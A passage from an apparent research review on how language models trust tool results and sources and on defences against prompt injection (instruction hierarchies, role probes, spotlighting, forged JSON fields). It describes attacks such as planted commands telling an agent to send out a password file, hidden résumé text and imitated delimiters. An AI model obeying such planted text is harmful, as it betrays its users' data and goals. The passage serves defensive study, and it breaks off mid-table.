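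Some of this is expected, because a model uses tools to get facts it does not know. So Yang and colleagues also looked at questions that the model had answered correctly without a tool. On these questions, the model still replaced its right answer with the false result in 56.4% of cases for search, 26.8% for summaries and 33.5% for arithmetic.

To see whether the tool itself made the difference, they gave six models the same false content in three ways:

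| Content | As a tool result | From the user | As background context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Document summary | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Arithmetic | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

Only the arithmetic row fits the explanation that training taught models to believe anything from a tool. The models almost never accepted a wrong sum from a user, but accepted two in five from a program. If the explanation were right, false search results should also have been more convincing as tool results, but they were slightly less so. Models may have learned something narrower, such as that programs which calculate are nearly always right.

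This only partly explains the judging results. The mock tool fetched a stranger's answer, which is more like a web search than a calculation, and Yang and colleagues found no advantage for the tool channel in search. They also caution that their three conditions differed in more than the label, including whether the model could call tools. Neither study examined the training data.

A model can notice a problem with a false result and still accept it. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in cases where the models had adopted a false calculation. One model mentioned a conflict in 88% of these cases and the other in 96%, and their reasoning often contained the correct value. Yet across all the models in the study, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a false search result or calculation included a warning to the user.

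It is unclear whether stronger models will do better. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) gave agents a tool that classifies items in a network, and the stronger models deferred to it more. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer false results, though not with every tool. In their search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted roughly half of the plausible false answers.

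### Which sources models believe

Early work on this question looked at the text of the evidence. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed models two real web passages with opposite answers and counted how often the models agreed with each passage. The models, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat, favoured passages that were closely relevant to the question. Adding a line stating that a passage was about the question made the models substantially more likely to agree with it. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to find persuasive, had little effect or a negative one.

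These models are now old, and they had little chance to judge a source by its reputation, because Wan and colleagues did not supply web addresses or publication dates. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested reputation directly. They gave 13 models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the birth date of an invented person, and attributed each table to an invented source. If A is the answer in one of the tables, the preference for its source is

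$$SP = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named}),$$

where each $P$ is the probability that the model gives to A. Subtracting the second probability removes any liking the model already had for that answer.

All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without. Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. This ranking is a reasonable starting point, but the models had only a name in the text to judge by, and anyone who writes a document can put a government agency's name at the top.

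Repetition overturned the ranking. When Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against two copies of a table from a single social media user, every model favoured the repeated table. The second copy shifted preferences by an average of 30 percentage points compared with a single copy. Attributing the two copies to different users produced a shift of 34 points, while naming both users above a single copy produced a shift of only 6 points.

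The models responded strongly to the number of copies of a claim and only weakly to the number of witnesses. A careful reader would do the opposite, because only another witness adds new evidence. This weakness helps an attacker who can put the same claim on several fraudulent websites or into a document store that the assistant searches.

An instruction to weigh the sources and ignore repetition reduced the problem but did not remove it. Schuster and colleagues then trained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without repetition. This training and a prompt about credibility together reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preferences. The study used invented facts and multiple-choice answers without step-by-step reasoning, so the figures may not carry over to an assistant that reads real websites.

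Source names had much less effect when Yang and colleagues attached them to false search results. Six models adopted 75.4% of the false answers when the results had no label, 72.2% when they were labelled Reuters and 71.1% when they were labelled X. With a label rating the result's reliability as low, the models still adopted 70.3%. Schuster and colleagues always gave their models a rival table to choose, whereas these models mostly had only their own knowledge to compare with the search results. That may be why naming a doubtful source reduced adoption so little.

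### Hidden claims in résumés

When an assistant screens résumés, it must consider information from people who have a strong interest in the outcome. *ResumeShield* (2026) notes that the person being evaluated supplies the evidence. Applicants have no authority to tell the assistant how to rate them, but they are usually the best-informed sources on their own careers.

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ, dated from July 2019 to December 2025, for text that software would extract but a human reader would not see, such as white letters on a white page or letters one point high. They used a set of rules to pick out suspicious passages, then a language model to classify whether each was an attempt at manipulation.

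They flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1% of the total. Few of these hid a command to the model. In one of the two datasets, 90.5% of the flagged résumés hid only data, and in the other 95.7% did. The hidden data was most often a list of skills, but some applicants hid work experience, qualifications or requirements copied from the job advertisement.

Defences that look for commands will miss most of these cases, because a hidden list of programming languages reads like any other. PromptGuard and PromptArmor, two general detectors of prompt injection, found only 5% and 7% of the résumés with hidden text in a test set. Zhang and colleagues did much better by comparing the visible page with the extracted text.

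The 1% figure could be too high or too low. Manual checks suggested that 86% of the flags were right, which would lower it to about 0.9%. Zhang and colleagues also found no hidden text in 100 résumés that their detectors had passed, but a sample that small cannot rule out a miss rate of up to 3%, so the true share could be several times higher.

The practice also has not grown steadily. In the longer of the two datasets, the rate was between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. The earliest cases came before language models were commonly used for screening, and those applicants were probably trying to match keyword searches.

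Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the hidden text changed any hiring decisions. Their method flags hidden text without checking whether it is false, so it can flag a skill the applicant really has and miss an invented one in visible text.

### The cost of doubting tools

An assistant can refuse every command in a search result and still use the facts in it, because authority to command is separate from credibility about facts. This distinction answers much of the objection that an assistant would be useless if it doubted everything its tools returned, since it would learn nothing from a search and would have to ask its user to confirm every sum.

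The objection has some force for facts. Yang and colleagues instructed six models to compare tool results with their existing knowledge. This reduced how often they adopted false search results from 75.4% to 67.6%, but it also reduced their accuracy when the results were correct from 94.2% to 90.9%. Most tool results are correct in everyday use, so that loss could easily outweigh the gain. Several methods of further training caused a similar loss or did not reliably help.

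Checking preserved accuracy better than general suspicion did. When Yang and colleagues told the models to make more tool calls to verify results that conflicted with other information, accuracy with correct search results stayed at 94.2%. Adoption of false calculations fell from 40.2% to 30.4%, but adoption of false search results fell only to 70.0%. One likely reason is that the researchers had assigned each question a fixed false answer, so searching again would return the same one. To be useful, a check needs a source that the original error could not have affected.

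Never doubting a tool can also cause harm. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compared agents that received reliable tool results, persistently misleading results, or no tool evidence. Reliable results helped, but misleading ones could leave an agent worse off than having none. Instructions to be sceptical again brought only modest gains.

### How far to believe a source

Bayes' rule applies to a source's report as it does to an official-looking message. The report multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the probability that the source would make the report if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would do so if the claim were false. This ratio measures the source's credibility on the claim. A competent source has a high ratio because it seldom reports things that are false. But competence is limited to a subject. A program that adds up invoices is competent at addition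 but not at detecting fake invoices. A mail tool reliably reports which emails arrived, but this is no evidence that what the emails claim is true.

A claim is less credible when its source gains from being believed, because the source may make the claim whether or not it is true. That is why an applicant who admits to lacking a qualification is more believable than one who claims to have it. The assistant also has to consider the interests of the claim's real author. If a stranger has forged the sender's name or another field in a record, the assistant will be judging the wrong person's interests.

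Each independent source that confirms a claim multiplies the odds again by its own fraction. Two sources are independent if an error or lie in one would not make the same error more likely in the other. A website that copies another has a fraction of 1, so any number of copies leaves the odds unchanged.

The consequences of a mistake determine how probable a claim must be before the assistant acts on it, but they do not make the claim more or less probable. Suppose an email asks for payment to a supplier's new account and, as in the earlier example, a third of such requests are fraudulent, so the odds that this one is genuine are 2 to 1. If paying a forger would lose £10,000 and delaying a genuine payment would cost £100, paying at once is worthwhile only if the odds are better than 100 to 1.

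A second email from the same address would barely help, since a forger could send that too. A phone call to the number already on file is much better evidence. If the supplier would confirm a genuine change 95% of the time and wrongly confirm a forged one 1% of the time, a confirmation multiplies the odds that the change is genuine by 95, to 190 to 1. The assistant could then pay, if the user's instructions cover payments to a new account. If it were only drafting a payment for the user to review, a mistake would do far less harm, and it could work from the email alone as long as it pointed out the change of account.

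## Role labels and what the model takes to be the source

An assistant can judge a source's authority and credibility only if it knows what the source is. Role labels are the main evidence of this that the application supplies. An email that imitates a request from the user still enters the model's input under the tool label, so the label is better evidence of where the text came from than its wording is.

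Role labels can fail in two ways as evidence of a text's source. The application may put the user's label on text that someone else wrote, and the model may respond to the wording of a text more than to its label. Developers can correct wrong labels in ordinary software, but models have to be trained to act on correct ones, and it is not yet clear how well that training works.

### Third-party text under the user's label

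Developers of programs that summarise articles typically pasted each article into the same message as the task, so the model had no label to separate the two. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) advised them to put the task in the system message and the article in the user message. This suits a program whose users never type requests of their own. In an assistant that also takes requests, it puts a stranger's article under the same label as the user's requests, and the model has to rely on wording or quotation marks to tell them apart.

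Labels can also change during a task. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agent software can relabel text from a tool as a user message, and that in one case the same model then did what it had refused to do before. Even a model that ranked roles perfectly would make this mistake, because the label would be wrong.

### Training models to rank roles

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI attributed prompt injection to models giving a developer's instructions and a stranger's text the same priority. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program in its most privileged mode. They proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy that ranks system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own outputs, and tool outputs last.

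Under the ranking, a model can still follow some instructions from the lower ranks. If the system message sets up a chatbot that sells cars, a user may ask it to speak Spanish, because that request fits the developer's purpose. Wallace and colleagues called such instructions aligned. A request to sell a car for a dollar is misaligned, and so is a request to explain a physics equation, which has nothing to do with cars. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction, or refuse if it cannot otherwise continue.

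To teach models to follow aligned instructions, Wallace and colleagues split compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. They then trained the model to give the answer that suited the whole request. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked text.

For web browsing, they trained a second model to write instructions that would mislead the first, and planted these in search results. The correct answer was the one given for the clean results. They treated every instruction in a search result as misaligned, although they acknowledged that some, such as an instruction to click a link for a score, are harmless and relevant.

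This training made GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now long out of date, 63% better at resisting attempts to extract the system message. It also made the model more than 30% better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, even though the training data included no jailbreaks. However, the training also made the model sometimes refuse or ignore harmless requests.

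### IH-Challenge

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) introduced a newer training set in March 2026. Its design appears in full in a paper by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, where the order is system, developer, user, tool. Their rule starts with every response the model could give and works down the ranks. Write $R_{i-1}$ for the responses that are still acceptable when the model reaches rank $i$, and $A_i$ for those that the instructions at rank $i$ allow. Then

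$$R_i = R_{i-1} \cap A_i, \quad \text{unless this leaves nothing, in which case } R_i = R_{i-1}.$$

An instruction narrows the choice of response if it is compatible with all higher-priority instructions, and otherwise has no effect. For example, if the system message forbids the model to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model disregards the user's request.

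Read literally, the formula has the same gap as the 2024 Model Spec. A stranger's instruction would still limit which responses are acceptable, provided it didn't conflict with any higher-priority instruction. OpenAI's later "No Authority" level closes this gap.

Guo and colleagues wanted to avoid some problems with earlier training. A model can rank the instructions correctly and still fail a test because the task is difficult. A grader that is itself a language model can make mistakes, which the model being trained may learn to exploit. And a model that refuses whenever it sees a password will do well on many security tests without having learned to rank instructions.

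Guo and colleagues therefore chose easy tasks, such as including a particular word or keeping a PIN secret, and had a short Python program check each answer. In some tasks the model received a password along with a statement that it was not confidential, and a refusal counted as a failure. When they left these tasks out, the model's average score for resisting lower-ranked instructions rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but its helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

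An attacking model wrote the lower-ranked messages during training. It tried a message on the current version of the model in training, saw whether the answer passed the check, and revised the message within a fixed number of attempts. The model then trained on the final version. As it improved, the attacker had to find harder messages. These are some of the results for GPT-5-Mini, where a higher score is better:

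| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between system and user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Share of chats preferred to those of OpenAI's older o1 model | 0.71 | 0.66 |

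Training raised the model's average score across 16 tests of the ranking from 84.1% to 94.1%. The trained model also resisted more attacks that used fake system messages, which Guo and colleagues had kept out of the training data.

The perfect score on prompt injection came from a fixed set of attacks, so Guo and colleagues also tested attackers who could adapt. They paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bounty for success. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained version, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained version. Adding a second copy of the model to check answers for violations reduced this to 7.1%. Guo and colleagues also trained another model to attack the trained version, and its success rate started low but climbed during training. The defender could not learn during this test,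 so the result may understate what continuing its training would achieve.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and builds the severity of a violation into the training objective, on the view that violations at the top are worse. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) generates training pairs from two text-processing instructions. Python programs carry out both, so the correct and incorrect answers do not depend on another model's judgement.

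### Marking the data itself

Other researchers have focused on making the boundary around data clearer to the model. In StruQ (2024), Chen, Piet and colleagues had the application send the instruction and the data in separate parts of a structured query. They trained models on queries whose data part contained instructions, and the correct answer ignored those instructions. In SecAlign (2025), Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues used preference training to teach the model to prefer an answer that did the intended task over one that followed the planted instruction, given the same input.

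These methods still use tokens at the edges of a passage to separate data from instructions, so in the middle of a long web page, the nearest mark may be thousands of tokens away. Some designs instead mark every data token inside the neural network, which receives each token as a vector (a list of numbers). ASIDE, a 2025 design by Zverev and colleagues, rotates each data token's vector by a fixed angle, so a word in an email starts out with a different vector from the same word in an instruction. Guo and colleagues describe a related method that adds a learned vector for the role to each token's vector.

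A stranger who can only type words cannot remove a mark of this kind. But the application still has to decide which tokens are data, and it will mark a stranger's article wrongly if it has already classified the article as the user's text. The mark also affects the output only if the later layers of the network learn to use it.

### Tests of the ranking

One way to test whether labels matter is to give a model two conflicting instructions under different labels, then swap the labels. If the system message asks for an answer in French and the user asks for English, a model that gives the system message priority will answer in French. After the swap, it should answer in English. A model that answers in French both times is choosing between the instructions by their content, regardless of label.

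Studies including *Control Illusion* (Geng and colleagues, 2025) have tested such conflicts between system and user. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that studies that swapped instructions between roles often found no change in the output. Other research found that system messages lose priority as they get longer. GPT-5-Mini had a milder version of the problem before its extra training, failing in about one conflict in six.

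These tests measure only the output, which leaves the cause of a failure unclear. The model may have mistaken a user's message for a system message, or it may have identified the message correctly and followed it anyway. More training to obey the ranking could correct the disobedience but might do little for a model that misidentifies the source. Ye and colleagues therefore looked at what happens inside the network.

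### Measuring roles inside a model

At each layer of the network, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a property of the token from its hidden state. Ye and colleagues wanted a probe that predicts the role label. But in an ordinary chat, text under the user label also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on chats might learn to detect the style rather than the label.

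To avoid this, they took passages of ordinary web text that contained no chat and wrapped copies of each passage in five different labels. These were the labels for system, user, assistant and tool text, and for the model's own reasoning. The words were identical in all five copies, so the probe could learn only the differences that the labels made. For a token $t$ with hidden state $h_t$, the probe gives a probability for each role $r$:

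$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h_t + b_r)}{\sum_{s} \exp(w_s \cdot h_t + b_s)}.$$

Training sets the weights $w_r$ and the constant $b_r$, and the sum covers all the roles. Ye and colleagues call the probability for the user role Userness and the probability for the tool role Toolness.

Ye and colleagues first tried the probes on a short conversation about growing tomatoes, using gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. With the correct labels, the user's text had an average Userness of 74%, and the assistant's text scored 96% for the assistant role. Removing every label should have made the scores meaningless, but they stayed at 75% and 92%. When the researchers put the whole conversation under the user label, the assistant's text still scored 92% for the assistant role and only 1% for the user role.

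Ye and colleagues then repeated the comparison on four models with 200 conversations. They measured text in a user's style under the correct label and under a tool label. The second case occurs when a planted command reaches an agent through a web page.

| Model | Userness under the user label | Userness under the tool label | Toolness under the tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
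| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness fell by 3 to 12 percentage points. It would have fallen to about zero if the probe had responded only to the label, so the label had some effect, but style mattered far more. The label had even less effect on text in an assistant's style, which still scored 85% to 98% for the assistant role under the tool label.

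For system text, the strongest cue was position. When Ye and colleagues placed a correctly labelled system message 100 tokens into the input of gpt-oss-20b, it scored about 5% as system text, while unlabelled text at the start scored close to 100%. This may help explain why long system messages lose priority, since their later lines are further from the start.

They also tried to predict which instruction would win in 160 conflicts that used prompts from *Control Illusion*. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case where the user's instruction won gets a higher score than one where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Predictions based on the ratio of the system score to the user score reached 0.74, compared with 0.59 for predictions based on the number of tokens. The probe scores therefore only partly predicted which instruction the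 model would follow.

### Role confusion and successful attacks

Ye and colleagues use the term role confusion for cases where untrusted text resembles a more trusted role in the model's internal representation. They tested whether role confusion predicts successful attacks. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to send a file of passwords and keys to an outside address. They kept the command the same and wrote 212 versions of the text around it. Some versions attributed the command to the user, while others attributed it to a tool or gave no source.

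In 1,000 trials, researchers measured the Userness of the command alone and recorded whether the agent sent the file. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest Userness band and 70% of the time in the highest. Of the texts surrounding the command, 24% named the user as the source, but all of those in the top 5% by Userness did. A plain statement about who wrote a passage could thus change how the model represented the passage, even though the attacker had written both.

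Surroundings that named the user might have been more persuasive for some other reason. To check this, Ye and colleagues fitted a statistical model that included Userness and the role named in each surrounding. Among surroundings that named the same role, an increase of ten percentage points in Userness was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of success. In a separate test, they found that a model could give text resembling its own reasoning the trust it normally gives that reasoning.

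The agent trials covered only one model (gpt-oss-20b), one command and pages from ten Wikipedia articles. In another test with ordinary planted commands, this model obeyed 26% of the time and the others at most 2%, so the pattern may not be as strong in models that resist better. The correlation also does not prove that Userness caused the agent to obey, because the surrounding text could have raised Userness and separately made the command more persuasive.

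In the experiment with mock tool calls, the tool role made attacks on judges more successful, whereas Ye and colleagues found that a tool label slightly reduces Userness. The two studies mostly used different models and tasks, but an attack's success probably depends on more than its likeness to user text.

### Controls for format and template

Two papers from October 2026 tested related signals with tighter controls. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model represents the difference between an instruction and data when formatting doesn't distinguish them. Each prompt contained a command, such as to add two numbers. In half the prompts, the user asked the model to carry out the command, and in the other half, the user asked for a summary of a note containing it. In both cases, the command appeared with and without quotation marks.

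Yu and colleagues trained probes on 1,440 prompts for each of two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the hardest test they reversed the link between quotation marks and data, so a probe that relied on quotation marks would fail. The probes still reached an AUROC of about 0.92. A classifier that used only surface features such as length, position and punctuation reached 0.51, which is no better than guessing.

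This weakens any general claim that models have only surface cues to go by. In these tests, the hidden states distinguished commands the model was asked to carry out from commands it was asked to summarise. But the distinction came from the user's request, and no role label conflicted with a misleading style, so the result is compatible with the finding that style outweighs labels. It suggests that models can work out the status of a passage from a clear request, at least when nobody is trying to deceive them.

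Yu and colleagues also tested whether changing this signal changes what a model does. They computed a role direction, which is the average hidden state for instructions minus the average for data. Then they took pairs of prompts, one asking for the weather and the other for a calculation, and copied the part of the hidden state along this direction from one prompt to the other. Doing this in layers 18 to 22 of Qwen-2.5-7B switched the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of 100 pairs, while doing it in layers 8 to 16 never did.

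Both prompts in each pair were genuine user requests. If the direction encoded only the difference between instructions and data, its value should have been almost the same in both prompts, and copying it should have changed little. The switch suggests that the direction also encodes information about the task. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts required different tools and that the test did not isolate role.

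Yu and colleagues studied attacks in AgentDojo, a test environment where agents do office tasks that involve planted commands. The role direction partly separated successful attacks from failed ones, with an AUROC of up to 0.835. Ye and colleagues found something similar with Userness. Although the role direction helped predict which attacks would succeed, editing the hidden states along it did little to stop attacks in a simulated workplace chat, where the success rate stayed near its starting value of 34.6%. An edit based on the difference between successful and failed attacks reduced the rate to 21.2%. Editing along the role direction did help in simpler constructed tasks, where it reduced successful attacks from 46% to 26%.

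The other October paper, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapts the role probe and compares it with four other internal measures. Every attack and every harmless example had the same layout, so differences in the template could not give the attacks away. The test included 2,000 attacks on each of two models. For each measure, the table gives the AUROC for telling attacks from harmless text, separately for attacks that succeeded and attacks that failed:

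| Measure | Qwen3.6, succeeded | Qwen3.6, failed | Gemma 4, succeeded | Gemma 4, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness to a trusted role | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention to the untrusted text | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The role score detected successful attacks better than failed ones on both models, though the difference was small on Gemma 4. This supports a link between role confusion and attack success. A measure of attention, which tracks how much the model draws on the untrusted text instead of the user's task just before it answers, did better on successful attacks in both models. Role confusion may be only one of several ways untrusted text influences the answer.

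The test also differs from the original in that it measured likeness to system text, not user text, and placed the untrusted content inside a user message under a heading, so there was no tool label for the model to disregard. Of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma 4, 234 came from a procedure that added wording to make the planted instruction look authoritative. Such wording could raise both the role score and the success rate, which makes it more notable that the role score separated the two groups so weakly on that model.

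### Memorised patterns or perception of source

Ye and colleagues go further, arguing from their probes that current models resist planted commands by recognising memorised patterns from known attacks rather than by perceiving the source. This would explain why models with nearly perfect test scores still fail against people who keep changing their wording. It would also mean that training on more attacks could never fully solve the problem, since every new wording might need its own examples.

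Some of the evidence from training fits this view. The attacking model that Guo and colleagues trained against a fixed defender kept finding attacks that worked. But the same defender resisted kinds of attack that were not in its training, and the 2024 training on GPT-3.5 Turbo improved resistance to jailbreaks even though the training data contained none. A model that had memorised particular wordings probably would not do this. If "pattern" includes something as broad as an attempt to override earlier instructions, the results are easier to explain, but the view then predicts much less about which attacks will fail.

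A model may also resist a planted command because the command is irrelevant to its task, even if the model cannot tell who wrote it and has never seen a similar one. For example, a model asked to summarise an email may ignore a command to send a file. Wallace and colleagues trained for this kind of judgement when they separated aligned from misaligned instructions, and the probes of Yu and colleagues show that small models represent at least some of the information it requires. However, a planted command that fits the task could still succeed, such as a stranger's request to pay one more invoice when the task is to pay invoices.

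The probe results may not apply to the most capable models. Ye and colleagues probed four models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Yu and colleagues used models with at most 9 billion. Probing requires access to a model's hidden states, so outsiders cannot probe the leading closed models. Larger models, or models with more training on the ranking, might represent labels more strongly.

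A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, so it measures only certain directions among thousands. A high Userness score under a tool label shows that a user's style pushes the hidden state in the direction that a user label would, but the model could still hold information about the tool label in another direction that the probe gives little weight. Ye and colleagues answer that labels, style and plain claims about the author all move the same score, and that the score predicts behaviour. These findings make the score meaningful, but they could also occur if the model kept a separate record of the label and often failed to use it.

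A more direct test would be to train a probe on text in a user's style, half of it under the user label and half under the tool label. If the probe could recover the true label in new conversations, the model would have the information, and training could aim to make the model use it. If the probe could not, that would support designs such as ASIDE, which mark every token as it enters the network.

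## JSON fields, delimiters and metadata

Role labels apply to whole messages, but a single tool result often contains text from several writers. An email record, for example, has one role label, and only punctuation separates the sender's address from the words the sender wrote. A conventional program can rely completely on that punctuation, but a language model uses it as one clue among others, and a stranger can imitate the punctuation.

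### What a parser guarantees

Here is a harmless email record in JSON:

```
{
  "id": "msg-2041",
  "sender": "canteen@example.com",
  "subject": "Friday's menu",
  "body": "The soup is \"Green Garden\" and we close at 2."
}
```

The quotation marks around each value are delimiters, characters that show where one part of the data ends and the next begins. The body also contains quotation marks, which the mail tool escaped by putting a backslash in front of each. A parser always treats an escaped quotation mark as part of the text and an unescaped one as the end of the value, so the name of the soup stays inside the body.

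If $s$ is the function that writes a record $x$ as JSON, and $p$ is the parser, then for every record

$$p(s(x)) = x.$$

This holds whatever the correspondent typed. If they typed a complete second email into the body, with braces, field names and somebody else's address, the parser would still return one email, with all of that text in its body.

The guarantee covers only the boundaries between values, and it helps only programs that use the parser. It doesn't show that the canteen closes at 2, or who wrote each value. The mail service generates the identifier and the sender's address, while the correspondent writes the subject and the body. The whole record is valid, but the format doesn't distinguish the trusted values from the untrusted ones. A developer has to know how the mail system works to tell them apart.

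Labelling a field as metadata does not make it trustworthy either. For example, whoever shares a file chooses its name. *SPA* (2026), a security design for agents that keep working across several requests, raises the same concern about tools. An agent's input normally includes each tool's name, description and schema, and a malicious provider could write these to make the model favour its tool, even before any tool has run.

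### The remedy for SQL injection

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because they fix the structure of the command before the visitor's text arrives. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, recommends them and strongly discourages the alternative, escaping the visitor's text and inserting it into the command. Escaping rules differ between databases, and escaping cannot guarantee protection in every case.

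The developer of an assistant can also pass the text of an email to the model's provider separately from the instructions, much as a parameterised query separates data from commands. However, the template then combines the email and the instructions into one sequence. A language model has no separate step for processing structure, so David C expects no fix equivalent to parameterised queries.

Even in SQL, parameterised queries do not check whether a value is appropriate. OWASP warns that an attacker can replace a legal value with one that the application is allowed to access but the attacker is not. For example, a visitor might enter another customer's number, and the query would look it up correctly. Programmers need separate access controls to prevent that.

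### How accurately models read JSON

Models make mistakes with structured data even when nobody is trying to deceive them. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,298 questions about JSON from real services, including hotel bookings, car hire and company filings. Some questions required the model to find a single value, and others to filter or combine entries. The best model answered about 77% correctly.

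The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are no longer current, and newer ones may well do better. But as the JSON grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral-large, and the models were better at finding answers near the end. A parser's accuracy would not depend on the length of the JSON or the position of the answer in this way.

Kate and colleagues also had the models write a short program to extract the answer. All 15 models were more accurate this way when the question involved filtering or combining entries, but 10 of them did better on single values by reading the JSON directly.

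Such a program should also be safer, because a real parser would keep a forged record inside its field. But the study did not test attacks, and the most accurate programs came from models that had seen the full JSON, including any text a stranger had written there, rather than only the schema.

### Delimiters and spotlighting

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, by Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024), describes three ways to make the boundaries of untrusted text more obvious to models. Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the text. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words. Encoding rewrites the text in a form such as base64, which represents data with a limited set of characters and which capable models can read. In each case, the system message explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked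 text.

They tested these methods on 1,000 artificial documents, each with a planted command to reply with a single keyword. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiting roughly halved the attack success rate from about 60%. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% when the model summarised documents and 8.0% when it answered questions about them. Encoding reduced these rates to 0.0% and 1.8% respectively, but GPT-3.5 Turbo often misread encoded text, which GPT-4 handled much better.

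Hines and colleagues advised against delimiting even then, because an attacker who learns the symbols can type them. For datamarking, they suggested generating a new random marker for every request. If the marker has $k$ characters from a set of $N$, an attacker has a $1/N^k$ chance of guessing it. With five characters from a set of 30, that is about one in 24 million.

Hines and colleagues compared the underlying problem to early telephone networks, which sent control tones over the same line as the callers' voices. Hackers learned to imitate the tones and made free long-distance calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel, but the researchers saw no straightforward way to do the same in current language models.

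Spotlighting has performed poorly against determined attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured success rates as low as 1% for fixed attacks but above 95% for attacks adapted to the defence.

Spotlighting may also work for a different reason than its designers intended. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers inserted markers every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of emails. They found the markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger attacks. If so, the markers may make a planted command harder to read without making its source much clearer.

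Delimiting is still a common baseline, used for example in *RAISED* (2026), an October paper on training agents to resist injection. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) tested it against the strongest of three standard attacks. Delimiting reduced the attack's success rate from 26.5% to 23.3% on gpt-oss-120b, from 22.2% to 13.2% on Llama 3.1 70B, and from 29.8% to 25.1% on Qwen3-32B. David C considers marking worthwhile because it makes attacks harder, but he tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

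### Forged records inside a field

Delimiters around an email may help a model identify where the email ends, but they don't separate the sender's address from the body inside it. Choi and colleagues studied attacks on this boundary between fields. Data injection requires only that a model confuse trusted data with untrusted data, which can happen even if the model separates instructions from data perfectly.

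An attacker can put text that imitates the surrounding format into a field that outsiders can edit. The model may then treat that text as an extra record, such as a second email from a sender the attacker chose. SQL injection requires the exact delimiter because the database's parser accepts nothing else, but a model can accept an approximate one.

Choi and colleagues built 157 test cases from seven kinds of record:

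| Record | Field with the planted text | Field the attacker wanted to change | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar event | Summary | Start time, identifier | 8 |
| File in cloud storage | File name | Identifier, file type | 10 |
| GitHub comment | Body | Author | 32 |
| GitHub issue | Body | Author, title | 25 |
| Email | Body | Sender, subject | 15 |
| Review of a research paper | Title | Status, average score | 22 |
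| Web page element | Visible text | Identifier | 45 |

Some of the target fields do not deserve much trust themselves. For example, whoever opens an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, also chooses its title. For such fields, the test shows only whether text in one field can change what the model reads in another.

The models had to answer simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar contained. An attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's data as the answer. In the JSON cases, the planted quotation marks were escaped, so a parser would have kept them inside their field. Web agents don't escape page text in this way, so in those cases the attacker could use the real delimiters. These are the results in per cent:

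| Model | Correct answers without an attack, JSON | Attack success, JSON | Attack success, web page |
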